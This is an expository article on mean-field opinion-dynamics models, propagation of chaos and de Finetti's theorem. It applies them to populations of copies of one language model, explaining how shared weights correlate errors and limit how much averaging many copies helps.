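# Mean-field models of opinion when the population is made of copies of one AI model

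## Mean-field models of opinion and what copies of a model share

A mean-field model of opinion describes how views spread through a large population, using one equation for a typical member instead of a separate equation for each person. Physicists devised the method for gases and magnets, where nobody can follow each particle. The "mean field" is the average effect of all the other particles on any one of them. Since the early 1970s, physicists and mathematicians have applied the method to people who influence each other's views. This work grew into the field of opinion dynamics, which now also spans sociology, economics and computer science.

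The classical models describe separate people, each with their own experiences and mistakes. Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, are different because a company trains one model and runs many copies of it. Many accounts in an online discussion, or the advisers that a whole population consults, may therefore be copies of one program with the same weaknesses. Whether one equation can still describe such a population, and how much anyone learns from it, depends on what the copies share.

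### Three rules of opinion change

In their review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), Starnini, Baumann and colleagues define an opinion as a subjective view, as opposed to a factual statement that is true or false whoever holds it. The models represent an opinion as a number, which may be 0 or 1 for a referendum, one of eleven points on a survey scale, or any value between 0 and 1. In a group of N agents, xᵢ(t) denotes the opinion of agent i at time t. A model is a rule for updating these opinions from one moment to the next.

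The oldest rule is averaging. The psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its standard form in 1974:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to the opinion of agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), Hegselmann and Krause state that repeated averaging brings a group toward consensus from any starting point if, for every two agents, there is some agent to whom both give positive weight.

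That is a weak condition, and it makes agreement suspiciously easy to get. Robert Abelson had complained in 1964 that universal agreement came out of a very broad class of models, and wondered what one would have to assume to produce the two camps that researchers find in divided communities. The answer of Hegselmann and Krause was bounded confidence, in which agents heed only opinions near their own:

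xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

The number ε is the confidence bound. An agent gives equal weight to everyone whose opinion is within ε of its own, including itself, and no weight to anyone else. The weights therefore change as the opinions change, which makes the mathematics much harder than DeGroot's, so Hegselmann and Krause relied heavily on simulation.

The voter model, which dates from the 1970s, does without compromise. Opinions are yes or no, and at each step one person, picked at random, copies a randomly chosen neighbour:

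xᵢ(t+1) = xⱼ(t), with j drawn at random

Random copying is closely related to deterministic averaging. If agent i copies agent j with probability aᵢⱼ, agent i's expected opinion after copying is exactly the DeGroot average. *The charm of independent voters* (2025) therefore treats DeGroot's model as the mean-field version of the voter model. *The Voter Model with Opinion Graph* (2026) adds bounded confidence to copying, so that an agent adopts another's opinion only if the two opinions are neighbours on a graph of compatible views.

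### From five people to five million

Suppose five people have opinions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Under DeGroot averaging with equal weights, all five reach the mean, 0.46, in a single round. Under bounded confidence with ε = 0.25, the three low opinions meet at 0.2 and the two high ones at 0.85. The two groups are then 0.65 apart, far more than ε, so their opinions stop changing. For the voter model, the two high opinions count as yes and the other three as no. People copy one another until everyone agrees, and if anyone can meet anyone, the chance that they agree on yes is two in five, the share of yes at the start.

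Five people who each answer yes or no can do so in 32 ways. Five million people can do so in 2 to the power of 5,000,000 ways, a number about one and a half million digits long, and no computer can track a probability for each. But if anyone can meet anyone, we only need to track how many people hold each opinion, not who holds it. Starnini and colleagues note that this simplification is exact under all-to-all contact. The number of people who answer yes has six possible values in a group of five and 5,000,001 in a group of five million.

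When opinions lie on a continuous scale, the head-count becomes a histogram. Mathematicians call the actual spread of opinions in a population at a given moment the empirical distribution. Chen, Nikolaev and Prömel (2023), in *Hegselmann-Krause Model with Environmental Noise*, write it as an average of N spikes, one for each agent. The bounded-confidence rule depends only on this distribution. With ε = 0.25, computing the next opinion of an agent at 0.3 requires knowing how many agents hold each opinion between 0.05 and 0.55, but not which agents they are.

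Size does something else as well: it tames chance. Suppose that each person in the voter model looks at somebody else's opinion once a day, on average, and adopts it, and also switches sides for no outside reason once every ten days. Let x be the share of yes. Copying turns noes into yeses at the rate x(1−x) and yeses into noes at the same rate, so on average it cancels. Spontaneous switching adds 0.1(1−x) to the yes side each day and takes away 0.1x. What remains is

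dx/dt = 0.1(1 − 2x)

This mean-field equation tracks only the share x, with no individuals and no randomness, and its solution moves to one half and stays there. That prediction is excellent for five million people, since the actual share will almost never stray more than two tenths of a percentage point from half. It is useless for a group of five, where one person's change of mind moves the share by twenty points and the group is unanimous about half of the time. Starnini and colleagues put the boundary between the two regimes where the rate of spontaneous switching times the number of people, N, equals 1. In this example the product is 0.5 for the small group and 500,000 for the large one. Random fluctuations in the share shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so they are a thousand times smaller in a population a million times larger.

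A richer model shows more clearly who the "typical agent" is. In *The incremental voter model*, Cao and Gong (2026) let opinions run in whole steps from −k to k, such as from far left to far right. A listener meets a randomly chosen persuader and moves one step up with probability (k + the persuader's opinion)/2k, and otherwise one step down, unless the move would take the listener off the scale. The mean-field equation replaces the persuader's opinion with m, the average opinion of the whole population. The typical agent therefore moves up with probability (k + m)/2k, responding to the overall distribution rather than to any particular agent. Cao and Gong first derive the equation by assuming that the two agents who meet are statistically independent, meaning that if you already know the overall distribution, learning one agent's opinion doesn't help you predict the other's. They then prove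 that the equation holds in the limit of a large population, provided the agents start out independent. Most proofs of this kind rely on the same independence assumption, which is in doubt when the agents are instances of a single AI model.

### How a copy produces an answer

A language model is a very large formula containing billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A copy, or instance, is one running use of the model.

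*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes mathematically how a language model generates text. The formula takes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token in a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 100,000. The computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the formula again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds of such draws, and an early draw can influence all the later ones.

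In Krishnamurthy's worked example, the candidates for the next token are "cat", "ball" and "car", with probabilities 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. Halving it squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises "cat" to about 0.86 and lowers "car" to 0.02. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the limit of zero temperature, the model always chooses the most likely token.

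If five million copies receive this prompt at the original temperature, about 3.3 million of them will continue with "cat", though nobody can predict which ones. Each copy samples separately from the same probabilities, because the weights and the prompt are the same. Real copies rarely receive identical prompts, so it helps to consider each factor that shapes an answer separately.

| Ingredient of an answer | Do copies have it in common? |
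|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Training data and its cutoff date | Yes |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts ahead of the user's words) | Often; usually within one product |
| Outside sources, such as a search engine or a document store | Often |
| Update schedule | Usually; a new version replaces the old one across a whole service |
| User | No |
| Conversation history | No |
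| Random draw | No; at temperature zero there is none |

Anything in this table that affects all copies alike is a shared factor. The training data are one because they shape the weights. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains that patterns over-represented in the training text become over-represented in the output, and that a model has no direct knowledge of anything after its cutoff date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024. Every copy therefore had the same gap of more than ten months, which only outside material, such as a search result, could fill.

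Among the sources of difference in the lower rows of the table, only the random draw is independent across copies by construction. Different users and histories also make copies behave differently, but they can be correlated. After an election or an earthquake, many people type nearly the same question on the same evening, so their conversations start from nearly the same place without any coordination.

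### Copies that talk to each other and people who ask copies

Copies enter opinion dynamics in two different ways, and in one of them the copies are the population. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) made each agent in a network an instance of a language model and gave it an opinion from 0 to 6 on whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship once no original part is left. At each step, the program pairs an agent with a random neighbour. It prompts one to argue for its position and the other to accept, reject or ignore the argument. The second agent's opinion moves one point towards the first's if it accepts and one point away if it rejects.

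This looks much like the incremental voter model, except that the probability of acceptance is a property of the model's weights that no one has written down. When Cau and colleagues ran comparable networks with two different language models, the opinions evolved in substantially different ways. Within each run, every agent used the same model. All the voters in the voter model follow one rule too, but the new feature here is that the agents also share a source of error.

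In the other setting the population consists of people, and the copies are their advisers. The nearest classical relative is a model that Michael Taylor published in 1968, in which people listen to each other and also to outside sources of communication. With a single source at position c it reads

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + bᵢ(c − xᵢ)

where bᵢ measures how far person i lets the source persuade them. Taylor had something like a broadcaster in mind, with one message for all. An AI assistant composes a new answer for each user, so c would have to vary from person to person around something that the answers have in common. The first term may even be zero: two people who have never met can still move in the same direction on the same day, because each of them asked a copy of the same model.

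### Closure, fixed limit and error cancellation

Saying that a mean-field model works for a population may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is closure, which means that a single equation for the distribution of opinions describes the population without information about particular agents. The voter model with spontaneous switching has this property at five million people, because today's share of people who hold the "yes" opinion is enough to calculate tomorrow's.

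A stronger claim is that the crowd has a fixed limit, meaning that the outcome is the same every time the crowd starts from the same distribution. Closure does not guarantee a fixed limit. The equation above contains no randomness, but an equation can describe a crowd correctly and still contain a random quantity that affects everyone at once.

Error cancellation is a separate claim that individual mistakes average out, so the mean of the crowd lies close to the truth. It makes sense only for questions with a right answer. Hegselmann and Krause open with such a question, in which the United Nations asks a panel of experts for one joint estimate of the world's population in 2020. The identity of Theseus's ship is not a question of this kind. None of the three rules of opinion change contains a term for the right answer, so even a rigorous proof that the mean-field equation holds does not establish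 whether errors cancel.

A town with one station clock shows how the claims can hold separately. Every morning each resident sets a wristwatch by the clock, typically with an error of a minute either way. During the day people meet at random, compare watches, and set both to the midpoint. If each person has one such meeting an hour, the error in the average of all the watches stays the same, while their variance V falls according to dV/dt = −V/2, with time in hours. Closure holds, since the equation tracks the town without any record of who met whom.

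Suppose that the clock is six minutes fast. The equation works as well as before, and the watches converge just as quickly, but around a time that is six minutes wrong. In a town of five million, the residents' individual errors cancel to within about three hundredths of a second, but the six-minute error remains in full, so error cancellation fails even though closure holds. Whether there is a fixed limit depends on the clock. If it is six minutes fast every day, the town's average error is the same every day. If a stationmaster resets it carelessly each morning, the town may run six minutes fast on Monday and two minutes slow on Tuesday, and having ten times as many residents would not make it steadier.

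## Why large populations become predictable: propagation of chaos

In the town with one station clock, residents set their watches separately each morning, but the watches stop being independent once people meet and compare them. After that, the time on one person's watch reveals the time on the other's. By evening, each resident has met several others, who had already met several others. The mean-field equation nevertheless assumes that two people who meet have independent watches.

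Physicists faced the same problem with gases. Ludwig Boltzmann derived his equation for a dilute gas by assuming that the velocities of two randomly chosen molecules are independent. Gottlieb notes in *The Propagation of Molecular Chaos by Markov Transitions* that this is not entirely realistic, because collisions must create some dependence even between molecules that start out independent. In a very large gas, though, the many other molecules should remove most of the dependence between any two. In 1956 Mark Kac made this expectation precise for an artificial gas whose particles collide at random. Henry McKean extended the idea in 1966 to particles that jitter continuously while influencing each other's drift. Sznitman's *Topics in propagation of chaos* (1991) introduced a method of proof that is still popular.

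"Chaos" in this field means independence. It has no connection with the chaos of weather forecasting, where tiny causes have large effects.

### Kac's definition and Sznitman's equivalence

Take N agents with opinions X₁, …, X_N, and suppose that they are exchangeable: swapping their labels changes none of the joint probabilities. Let f be some distribution of opinions. The population is chaotic, with limit f, if for every fixed number k and all bounded continuous functions φ₁, …, φₖ,

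E[φ₁(X₁) φ₂(X₂) ⋯ φₖ(Xₖ)] → E_f[φ₁] E_f[φ₂] ⋯ E_f[φₖ] as N → ∞

Here E is the expected value, and E_f[φ] is the average of φ over the distribution f. The definition means that the opinions of any fixed number k of agents approach independent draws from f as the population size N grows. It does not require all N agents to be independent together. Wennberg (2011) notes in *Random Many-Particle Systems* that finitely many interacting agents of this kind are never exactly independent. Chaos propagates if a population that is chaotic at the start is still chaotic at every later time, with a limit f that follows the mean-field equation.

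The definition describes a few agents, but a forecaster usually wants to know about the whole population. Gottlieb credits Sznitman and Tanaka with a result that links the two. A population of exchangeable agents is chaotic exactly when its empirical distribution converges to the fixed, non-random distribution f. Hauray and Mischler (2018), in *On Kac's Chaos and Related Problems*, add that it is enough to check pairs of agents, because if any two become independent in the limit, so does any larger fixed number of them.

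A short calculation shows why pairs decide the matter. Let φ be 1 for an agent who answers yes and 0 for one who answers no, so that the average of φ is the share of yes. For exchangeable agents,

Var(share of yes) = Var(φ(X₁))/N + (1 − 1/N) Cov(φ(X₁), φ(X₂))

The first term vanishes as N grows, whatever the agents do, leaving the covariance of a single typical pair. If this covariance tends to zero, the share settles on a fixed number. Otherwise, the limit of the share is itself random. Conversely, when the empirical distribution is practically certain to be close to f, two agents picked at random are practically independent draws from f. A large population therefore has a fixed limit exactly when its typical pairs become independent.

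We cannot tell whether agents answer independently by checking them one at a time. If each agent answers yes with probability one half, the agents may be deciding separately or all following the same coin toss.

### An independent twin for every agent

Proving that chaos propagates means showing that interaction creates very little dependence between any two agents. Sznitman's method is easiest to follow in a linear model, in which each agent drifts towards the population average and also receives random shocks:

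dXᵢ = −κ(Xᵢ − X̄) dt + σ dBᵢ

X̄ is the average of all the opinions, and κ sets how strongly each agent's opinion is pulled toward it. Bᵢ is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Over a time t, it moves by a random amount with mean 0 and variance t, and σ sets the size of these shocks. Opinions can be any real number. The agents' starting opinions are independent draws from a distribution with mean m and variance V₀, and their shocks are also independent. This model is DeGroot averaging in continuous time, with equal weights and each agent's own noise added.

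The mean-field equation replaces the actual average X̄ with the expected opinion of a typical agent. Attraction to the average doesn't move the average, so this expected opinion stays at m for all time. The coupling proof now gives every agent an imaginary twin, with the same starting opinion and the same shocks, which obeys the mean-field equation:

dYᵢ = −κ(Yᵢ − m) dt + σ dBᵢ, with Yᵢ(0) = Xᵢ(0)

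The twin of agent i is drawn to the fixed number m and is not influenced by any other agent, so its opinion depends only on agent i's start and shocks. The proof uses both independence assumptions here. Because starts and shocks are independent across agents, the twins are exactly independent of each other at every time and for every N.

It remains to show that agents stay close to their twins. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the shocks, since agent and twin share them:

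d(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)/dt = −κ(Xᵢ − Yᵢ) + κ(X̄ − m)

The gap starts at zero, and only the difference between the actual average and m can open it. To find the size of that difference, average the N equations for the agents. The attraction terms add up to zero, and X̄ is simply the average of the starting opinions plus σ times the average of the N Brownian motions. Its variance is

Var(X̄) = V₀/N + σ²t/N

The first term has an N below the line because the starts are independent, and the second because the shocks are. If a single source of noise struck all agents together, the second term would be σ²t, and a larger population would not reduce it. Solving the equation for the gap shows that it is a weighted average of past values of X̄ − m, with weights that add up to less than 1. Its mean square therefore cannot exceed the largest variance of X̄ so far:

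E[(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)²] ≤ (V₀ + σ²t)/N

The agents in any small group thus stay close to their twins, which are independent, so the agents are nearly independent. This completes the proof for the linear model.

Suppose 10,000 agents with σ = 0.1 interact until t = 100. Without attraction, the shocks alone would typically move an individual a distance of 1. The shocks give the average opinion a variance of σ²t/N = 1/10,000, or a standard deviation of 0.01. If the starting opinions had a standard deviation of 0.2, they alone would give the average a standard deviation of 0.002.

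The third assumption is that influence is weak and symmetric, meaning that each agent contributes 1/N of the average to which everyone is drawn. If agent i instead has weight wᵢ in that average, with the weights adding up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is (V₀ + σ²t) times the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights make this sum 1/N, as before. But if one agent, such as a celebrity, has half the total weight, the sum is at least 1/4, so the standard deviation in the example is at least 0.5 however many agents there are.

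Symmetry is also not enough if a single agent can strongly influence the whole population. Gottlieb gives a rule under which everyone moves to yes if at least one agent is at yes, and everyone stays at no otherwise. Suppose that each of N agents starts at yes with probability 1/N, independently of the others. As N grows, the starting distribution of opinions converges to unanimous no, so the population is chaotic at the outset. But the chance that nobody starts at yes is about 37 percent in a large population, however large it is, so after one step the population is unanimous at no with that probability and unanimous at yes with probability of about 63 percent.

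Real influence is rarely linear, but the proof changes little when it is nonlinear. *Stochastic interacting particle systems* (Guérin, 2026) presents Sznitman's "laboratory example", in which agent i drifts at a rate equal to the average of b(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over all agents j. The function b describes how one agent affects another. We now compare the average influence of the twins with its expected value. The difference is an average of N terms, each with mean zero. Squaring the sum of these terms produces N squares and about N² cross-terms. Because the twins are independent, every cross-term is zero on average, so the mean square of the difference is of order N/N² = 1/N. If the twins were correlated, the cross-terms could add up to order N², and the error would not shrink as the population grew.

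The same construction works for much more complicated agents. *Particle method for the numerical simulation of the path-dependent McKean-Vlasov equation* (2022) uses it when an agent's next movement depends on its whole history, not just its present position. *Well-Posedness and Propagation of Chaos for Multi-Agent Models with Strategies* (Baldi and Morandotti, 2025) uses it for agents that each have a position and a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among possible actions. Both proofs again assume that starting states and shocks are independent across agents.

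Sznitman's coupling gives a looser bound than necessary on how far the agents are from independent. For k agents out of n, it shows that the squared distance between their joint distribution and that of k independent twins is at most of order k/n. Lacker (2021), in *Hierarchies, Entropy, and Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Diffusions*, improved this bound to order (k/n)² for a wide class of models, provided that the agents start close enough to independent. A linear example much like the one above shows that no better rate is possible in general. For ten agents out of 10,000, k/n is one thousandth and (k/n)² is one millionth, though each bound also includes a constant factor. The k agents still become nearly independent if k grows with n, as long as k/n tends to zero.

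### How long the prediction lasts

The noise term σ²t/N falls with the size of the population but rises with time. For any fixed t, a large enough population makes it negligible. For any fixed population, a long enough wait makes it large. With κ = 0.5, the linear example with 10,000 agents who all start at m develops as follows:

| Time t | Standard deviation of the population average | Correlation between two agents |
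|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.99 |

According to the mean-field equation, opinions settle into a bell curve around m with a standard deviation of 0.1. The actual population forms a bell curve of this width, but its centre wanders. By t = 10,000, the centre has typically moved as far from m as individual agents are from the centre. The two agents in the last column are correlated because both move with the centre. Their starting opinions and their shocks were independent, but the attraction has gradually turned everyone's shocks into a shared movement.

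In *Analysis of a diffusive interacting particle system* (2026), Guérin shows for a broad class of attractive forces that the squared gap between an agent and its twin is at most of order T²/N up to time T. Because only the population average drifts from its predicted value, Florent Malrieu subtracts it from every opinion, a method Guérin also presents. The squared gap is then at most a constant divided by N, for all time. In the linear example, an agent's distance from the average stays predictable to within about 0.001 even after the average has become unpredictable.

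For influence that is not purely attractive, the standard bounds deteriorate much faster. Suppose that changing an opinion by one unit changes its influence, or its response to influence, by at most L units. A gap between agents and twins then alters the influences, which can widen the gap. If g is the expected gap, the coupling argument gives

dg/dt ≤ 2Lg + C/√N, and hence g ≤ C(e^{2Lt} − 1)/(2L√N)

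The constant C measures how much influence varies from one agent to another. The exponential comes from the worst-case assumption that influence always amplifies a gap as much as L allows. Lacker's sharper result has the same weakness, since it applies only to populations of at least 6e^{γT} agents, where T is the time horizon and γ depends on the interaction. That is about 132,000 agents for γT = 10 and nearly three billion for γT = 20.

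Zhang and Mukherjee (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Boltzmann Mean-Field Limits for Anchored Binary Opinion Dynamics*, derive both a bound for finite times and a result for all time. In their model, agents meet in pairs at random moments, each agent having two meetings per unit of time on average, and both update their opinions. For the joint history of any k agents up to time T, the distance from k independent histories is at most

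k(k+1)(e^{4T} − 1)/(N − 1)

on a scale that runs from 0 to 2. The proof is a kind of genealogy. To reconstruct one agent's opinion, we must trace everyone it met, everyone those people had met before, and so on back to the start. If no person turns up twice in the histories of the k agents, then the histories involve separate people with separate starting opinions, and the k agents are independent. The average number of people in one history is e^{2T}, so the chance of an overlap grows roughly with its square and shrinks with N. Since this argument needs no smoothness, it also covers bounded confidence with a sharp threshold.

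The bound grows exponentially with time, so it is informative only briefly. For two agents out of 10,000, it is 0.03 at T = 1 and 1.8 at T = 2, close to the maximum of 2, when each agent has had only about four meetings. With five million agents, 500 times as many, the bound stays below 2 until about T = 3.6, which allows each agent roughly three more meetings.

The error may not grow with time even if the bound on it does. Cao and Cortez (2026), in *The fractal geometry of opinion formation*, study contrarian agents who move away from the extreme views they hear. An agent who hears −1 moves a fraction μ of the way to +1, and one who hears +1 moves a fraction λ of the way to −1. Their general bound on the error is C·e^{(μ+λ)t}/√N, but for μ = λ they prove a bound that does not grow with time. In that case, the expected opinion also decays to zero at a fixed exponential rate from any starting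 value.

Zhang and Mukherjee obtain their all-time result from anchors, fixed private baselines to which agents keep returning. In the simplest version, an agent with opinion x and anchor A meets a partner with opinion y and adopts

(1 − β − ω)x + ωy + βA

where β is the weight of the anchor and ω the weight of the partner. To test whether errors die out, imagine running the population twice, with the same anchors, meetings and random inputs but different starting opinions. At each meeting, the expected difference between the two runs shrinks at least by the factor 1 − β. If β is above zero on average, and the anchors and starting opinions are not too widely scattered, the largest error over all times tends to zero as N grows. The proof uses the genealogical bound for early times. At late times, both the finite population and the mean-field equation have forgotten where they started, and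 the distributions at which they arrive are close to each other.

In the linear example, adding an anchor term −β(Xᵢ − Aᵢ) to each agent's equation keeps noise from accumulating in the population average, whose variance never exceeds σ²/(2βN). With β = 0.05 and 10,000 agents, the average's standard deviation is about 0.003 at both t = 100 and t = 1,000,000. Without anchors, it was 1 at t = 1,000,000.

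Zhang and Mukherjee also show that the all-time result can fail if the difference between the two runs is only guaranteed not to grow. Their example is close to the voter model. When two agents meet, both adopt one of their two opinions, chosen with equal probability. If half of the agents start at yes, the mean-field equation predicts that half will always say yes. This correctly gives each agent's probability of saying yes, which stays at one half. But any finite population eventually becomes unanimous, so in the long run one half is the probability that the consensus is yes, not the share of agents who say yes. Reaching consensus takes a long time in a large population. With 10,000 agents, the expected value of x(1 − x), where x is the share of yes, takes about 7,000 meetings per agent to fall by half.

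A mean-field prediction can stay accurate even when agents have no anchors. When pairs of agents compromise by moving the same fraction of the way towards each other, without noise, the population's average opinion never changes, so chance affects it only through the starting opinions. Zhang and Mukherjee prove that the mean-field description holds for all time in this case.

### Biased agents and identical agents

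In the coupling proof, m is the mean of the distribution from which the agents draw their starting opinions. The proof holds for any m, whether or not it is accurate. If the agents in the linear example are estimating a quantity whose true value is 0.5 but start from independent draws with mean 0.7, their average at t = 100 is 0.7, give or take 0.01. Making the population a hundred times larger narrows the margin to 0.001 but leaves the error of 0.2 unchanged. Anchors can also preserve a shared error. If everyone's private baseline is too high by the same amount, the pull toward those baselines keeps the forecast of the group's opinions accurate for all time, but it also prevents the group from correcting its error.

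No step of the proof requires the agents to differ in character. In the linear example, they all have the same κ and σ and draw their starting opinions from the same distribution. Guérin calls exchangeability crucial for reducing a large population to one typical agent, and agents who all follow the same rule meet that requirement more easily than people with different temperaments. Copies of one language model that work from the same prompt meet it fully. But the coupling proof also requires independent starting opinions, and the copies' opinions may not be independent because the same weights help produce them all.

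## What identical weights do to independence

Copies of one AI model are independent in one sense and dependent in another. The computer draws each copy's tokens separately, so one copy's random draws don't affect another's. But every copy uses the same weights, so a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. A theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 explains how both can be true.

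### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a mint makes lopsided coins, each biased to a different degree, and someone tosses one of them repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable, because their order makes no difference to any probability. They are not independent for someone who doesn't know the coin's bias, because nine heads in a row suggest that the coin favours heads, which makes a tenth more likely. Someone who knows the exact bias learns nothing about the coin from the nine heads, so the tosses are independent for that person.

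De Finetti showed that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no answers has this structure. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes such a sequence as equivalent to flipping one coin whose weight comes from a random draw. In symbols, let X₁, X₂, … be exchangeable, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then there is a probability distribution G on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

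P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dG(θ)

where k is the number of yeses among x₁, …, xₙ. Here θ is the chosen coin's probability of yes, and G describes the mint. As the number of answers grows, the share of yes converges to θ.

Opinions on a scale need more than a coin. De Finetti covered real numbers in 1937, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to much more abstract spaces in 1955, as *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) recounts. In the general version, a whole distribution of opinions, Λ, takes the place of θ. In a form equivalent to the one that Graham (2007) gives in *Chaoticity for Multi-Class Systems and Exchangeability Within Classes*, the theorem reads

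law of (X₁, X₂, …) = E[Λ ⊗ Λ ⊗ Λ ⊗ ⋯], with Λ = lim (δ_{X₁} + ⋯ + δ_{X_N})/N as N → ∞

The second formula defines Λ as the limit of the empirical distribution, which places a point mass δ at each agent's opinion. The first formula means we can picture the population as forming in two steps. First, a single Λ is drawn at random for the whole population. Then each agent draws an opinion from Λ, independently of the others.

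Suppose that K of N exchangeable agents say yes. Every arrangement of the K yeses is then equally likely, so questioning k agents is like drawing k balls without replacement from an urn with K yes balls and N − K no balls. If N is much larger than k, putting each ball back before the next draw would make little difference. Graham bounds that difference by k(k − 1)/N, on a scale from 0 to 2, which is 0.009 for ten agents out of 10,000. The ten agents' answers are therefore nearly independent once we know the share K/N, and any substantial dependence between them comes from uncertainty about that share.

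De Finetti's theorem requires a population that is infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Two agents who must always take opposite sides are exchangeable, but two flips of the same coin can't guarantee opposite results, whatever the coin's bias. Copies meet the requirement because an operator can always start one more. Bay and Yearick (2026) make this point in *When More Sampling Hurts*, where they apply the theorem to repeated answers from one model. Copies answering separately from the same instructions can therefore never be negatively correlated, so they cannot systematically offset one another's errors, though they may share them.

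Kac's chaos is the special case in which Λ is a fixed distribution. When Λ is random, the empirical distribution of opinions still converges, but its limit depends on the shared factor.

### One question or many

When the weights, the prompt and the question q are fixed, every copy has the same probability θ(q) of answering yes. Each copy's answer is drawn separately, so the answers are independent, and the share of yes answers approaches θ(q) as the population grows. If θ(q) is 0.7, then 70% of five million copies will answer yes, to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, each time they are asked.

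Bay and Yearick checked this with records of a small Llama model that attempted 500 competition mathematics problems, 256 times each, in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than it would if the attempts were independent coin tosses. The remaining correlation was about 0.0007.

Now let somebody pick the question at random from a long list. The share of yes still settles, but on 0.7 for one question, 0.05 for another and 0.98 for a third. Until we know the question, the limit is random, and one copy's answer is a clue to the next one's. The covariance of two answers splits into a part within questions and a part between them:

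Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[Cov(X₁, X₂ | q)] + Var(θ(q)) = Var(θ(q))

The first term is zero because the draws are separate. The second term is positive whenever the copies' shared leaning varies from question to question, and it does not depend on the number of copies.

An observer who doesn't know the model's leanings faces the same dependence even with a single question. Suppose the observer considers every probability θ of a yes, from 0 to 1, equally plausible. The first copy then says yes with probability one half, but if it does, the probability that the second also says yes rises to two thirds. After 700 yeses in 1,000 answers, the observer knows θ fairly well, and one more answer shifts the forecast for the next by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the copies have not changed. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) explains that assuming independent draws from an unknown distribution,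 with a prior over what it might be, is logically equivalent to assuming exchangeability.

Which reading applies depends on what one wants to know. To forecast how a population of copies will split on a particular motion, one holds the motion fixed and treats the copies as independent. To find out how often the crowd's verdict is right, one has to look across many questions, because on any single question the crowd is either right or wrong. Deciding how much more a unanimous thousand copies should count than one copy also requires looking across many questions.

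Once we fix the question, copies that have not yet interacted have the independent starting opinions that the coupling proof requires, with a mean m(q) that depends on the question. The mean-field equation then describes the population on that question, and the next question requires a new starting distribution. Closure therefore holds under both readings, but there is a fixed limit only while the question and the model stay the same. (A shared factor that keeps changing while the agents interact, such as a series of model updates, requires a different limit equation.)

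Copies remain exchangeable if each receives a prompt drawn separately from one pool, and θ(q) becomes an average over the pool. But a company might run the same model as a tutor and as a legal assistant, with different system prompts. Copies are then interchangeable within each product but not between the two. For this case Graham cites a version of de Finetti's theorem with one random distribution per class, which here means per product. Given both distributions, all copies are independent, even across products. The two distributions may still be closely related, because the same weights produce both.

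### The effective number of answers

For error cancellation, what matters is the distance from the truth. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) split the error of copy i on question q into three parts:

e(q, i) = μ + c(q) + u(q, i)

The overall bias μ is the model's average error over all questions. The shared error c(q) is the additional error that every copy makes on question q, and it averages zero over questions. The residual u(q, i) is the remaining error of a single copy, and it averages zero over the draws on each question. For example, a model that estimates the heights of buildings might overestimate by 2 metres on average and overestimate a certain tower by another 3, while one copy adds 9 more by chance.

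Let A be the variance of the shared error over questions and B the average variance of the residual. One copy's error then has variance σ² = A + B. Since the residuals of two copies are independent, their errors on the same question have covariance A, and the error correlation is ρ = A/σ². Averaging N copies leaves μ and c(q) as they are and replaces the residual with an average of N independent residuals, whose variance is B/N. The variance of the mean is therefore

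A + B/N = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, this falls towards ρσ² and no further. If M answers had no shared error at all, the variance of their mean would be σ²/M. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of answers,

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which never exceeds 1/ρ:

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
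| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

A million copies at ρ = 0.1 are worth about ten independent answers, and the first nine copies provide half of that. Bay and Yearick trace the formula to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Members of one household resemble each other, so a pollster learns less from a fifth person in the same house than from someone in another house. The formula still holds when some pairs of copies are more alike than others, as long as ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at between 0.4 and 0.6 across mathematics problems, which makes many copies worth about two independent answers.

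In the example of the buildings, let σ be 10 metres and ρ be 0.1. Apart from the overall bias, the error has a standard deviation of 10 metres for a single copy, 4.4 metres for the mean of ten copies, and 3.2 metres for the mean of a million. On any one tower, though, the mean of a million copies is typically within about a centimetre of the model's average answer, which may itself be several metres from the actual height.

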